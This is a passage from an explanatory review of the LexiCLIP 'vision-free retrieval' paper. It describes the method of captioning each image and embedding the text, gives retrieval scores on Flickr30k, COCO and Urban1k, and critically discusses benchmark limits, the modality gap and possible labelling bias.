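Ntinou, Xenos and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Free Retrieval*, took captions to an extreme by searching for images without comparing any image features. Their system, LexiCLIP, works in three steps:

1. A multimodal language model writes a detailed description of each image, plus a structured list of its objects and their attributes.
2. A text encoder with 0.3 billion parameters embeds this text.
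3. The same encoder embeds the user's query, and the system ranks the images by the similarity of their descriptions to it.

The team tested the published text encoder before and after tuning it on descriptions of 1.5 million images. Urban1k is a benchmark with long captions.

| Right image ranked first (%) | Flickr30k | COCO | Urban1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, L-sized | 67.3 | 37.0 | 51.4 |
| OpenCLIP, 2.5 billion parameters | 79.5 | 51.3 | 81.9 |
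| LexiCLIP, untuned | 69.5 | 41.7 | 86.9 |
| LexiCLIP, tuned | 79.2 | 52.7 | 97.1 |

Only the search is "vision-free". A model with an image encoder has to describe every picture beforehand, and it can omit or invent things. On COCO, the descriptions included the exact names of 69% of the labelled objects. The 69% probably understates how many objects they mentioned, because the count ignored synonyms.

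These scores reflect the benchmarks at least as much as the models. The queries are captions, so a system needs little more than a good caption of each image. Picking one image out of Flickr30k's 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, and picking one out of COCO's 5,000 takes about 12. Descriptions longer than 256 tokens gave almost no improvement, and a captioning model with 1 billion parameters worked as well as one with 8 billion. A high retrieval score therefore shows that a model has captured what people tend to mention. It is little evidence about the details that captions leave out, so it can't show whether text has filtered them out of an image embedding.

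LexiCLIP is also a useful test of the modality gap because it encodes both descriptions and queries with the same text encoder. Ntinou and colleagues measured a distance of 1.01 between the average image and text embeddings in SigLIP. In the untuned LexiCLIP, the distance between the average description and the average query was still 0.48. Differences in length and detail can evidently produce a gap without a second modality, as the information imbalance account predicts, although the fixed instruction that the team adds to each query may also contribute.

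The team blames the gap for part of CLIP's trouble with word order, but their results count against this. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, the untuned LexiCLIP scored 61.6% and a SigLIP model scored 65.7%, although LexiCLIP's gap was about half as large. Tuning raised LexiCLIP's score to 75.6%.

Ntinou and colleagues also built two benchmarks of short queries, on which LexiCLIP beat every contrastive model by a wide margin. They decided which images matched each query using the text encoder that LexiCLIP is built on and two multimodal language models, one closely related to LexiCLIP's captioner. They checked a fifth of the data by eye. The remaining labels may partly reflect which details those models detect, which would favour LexiCLIP over systems that work from the pixels.
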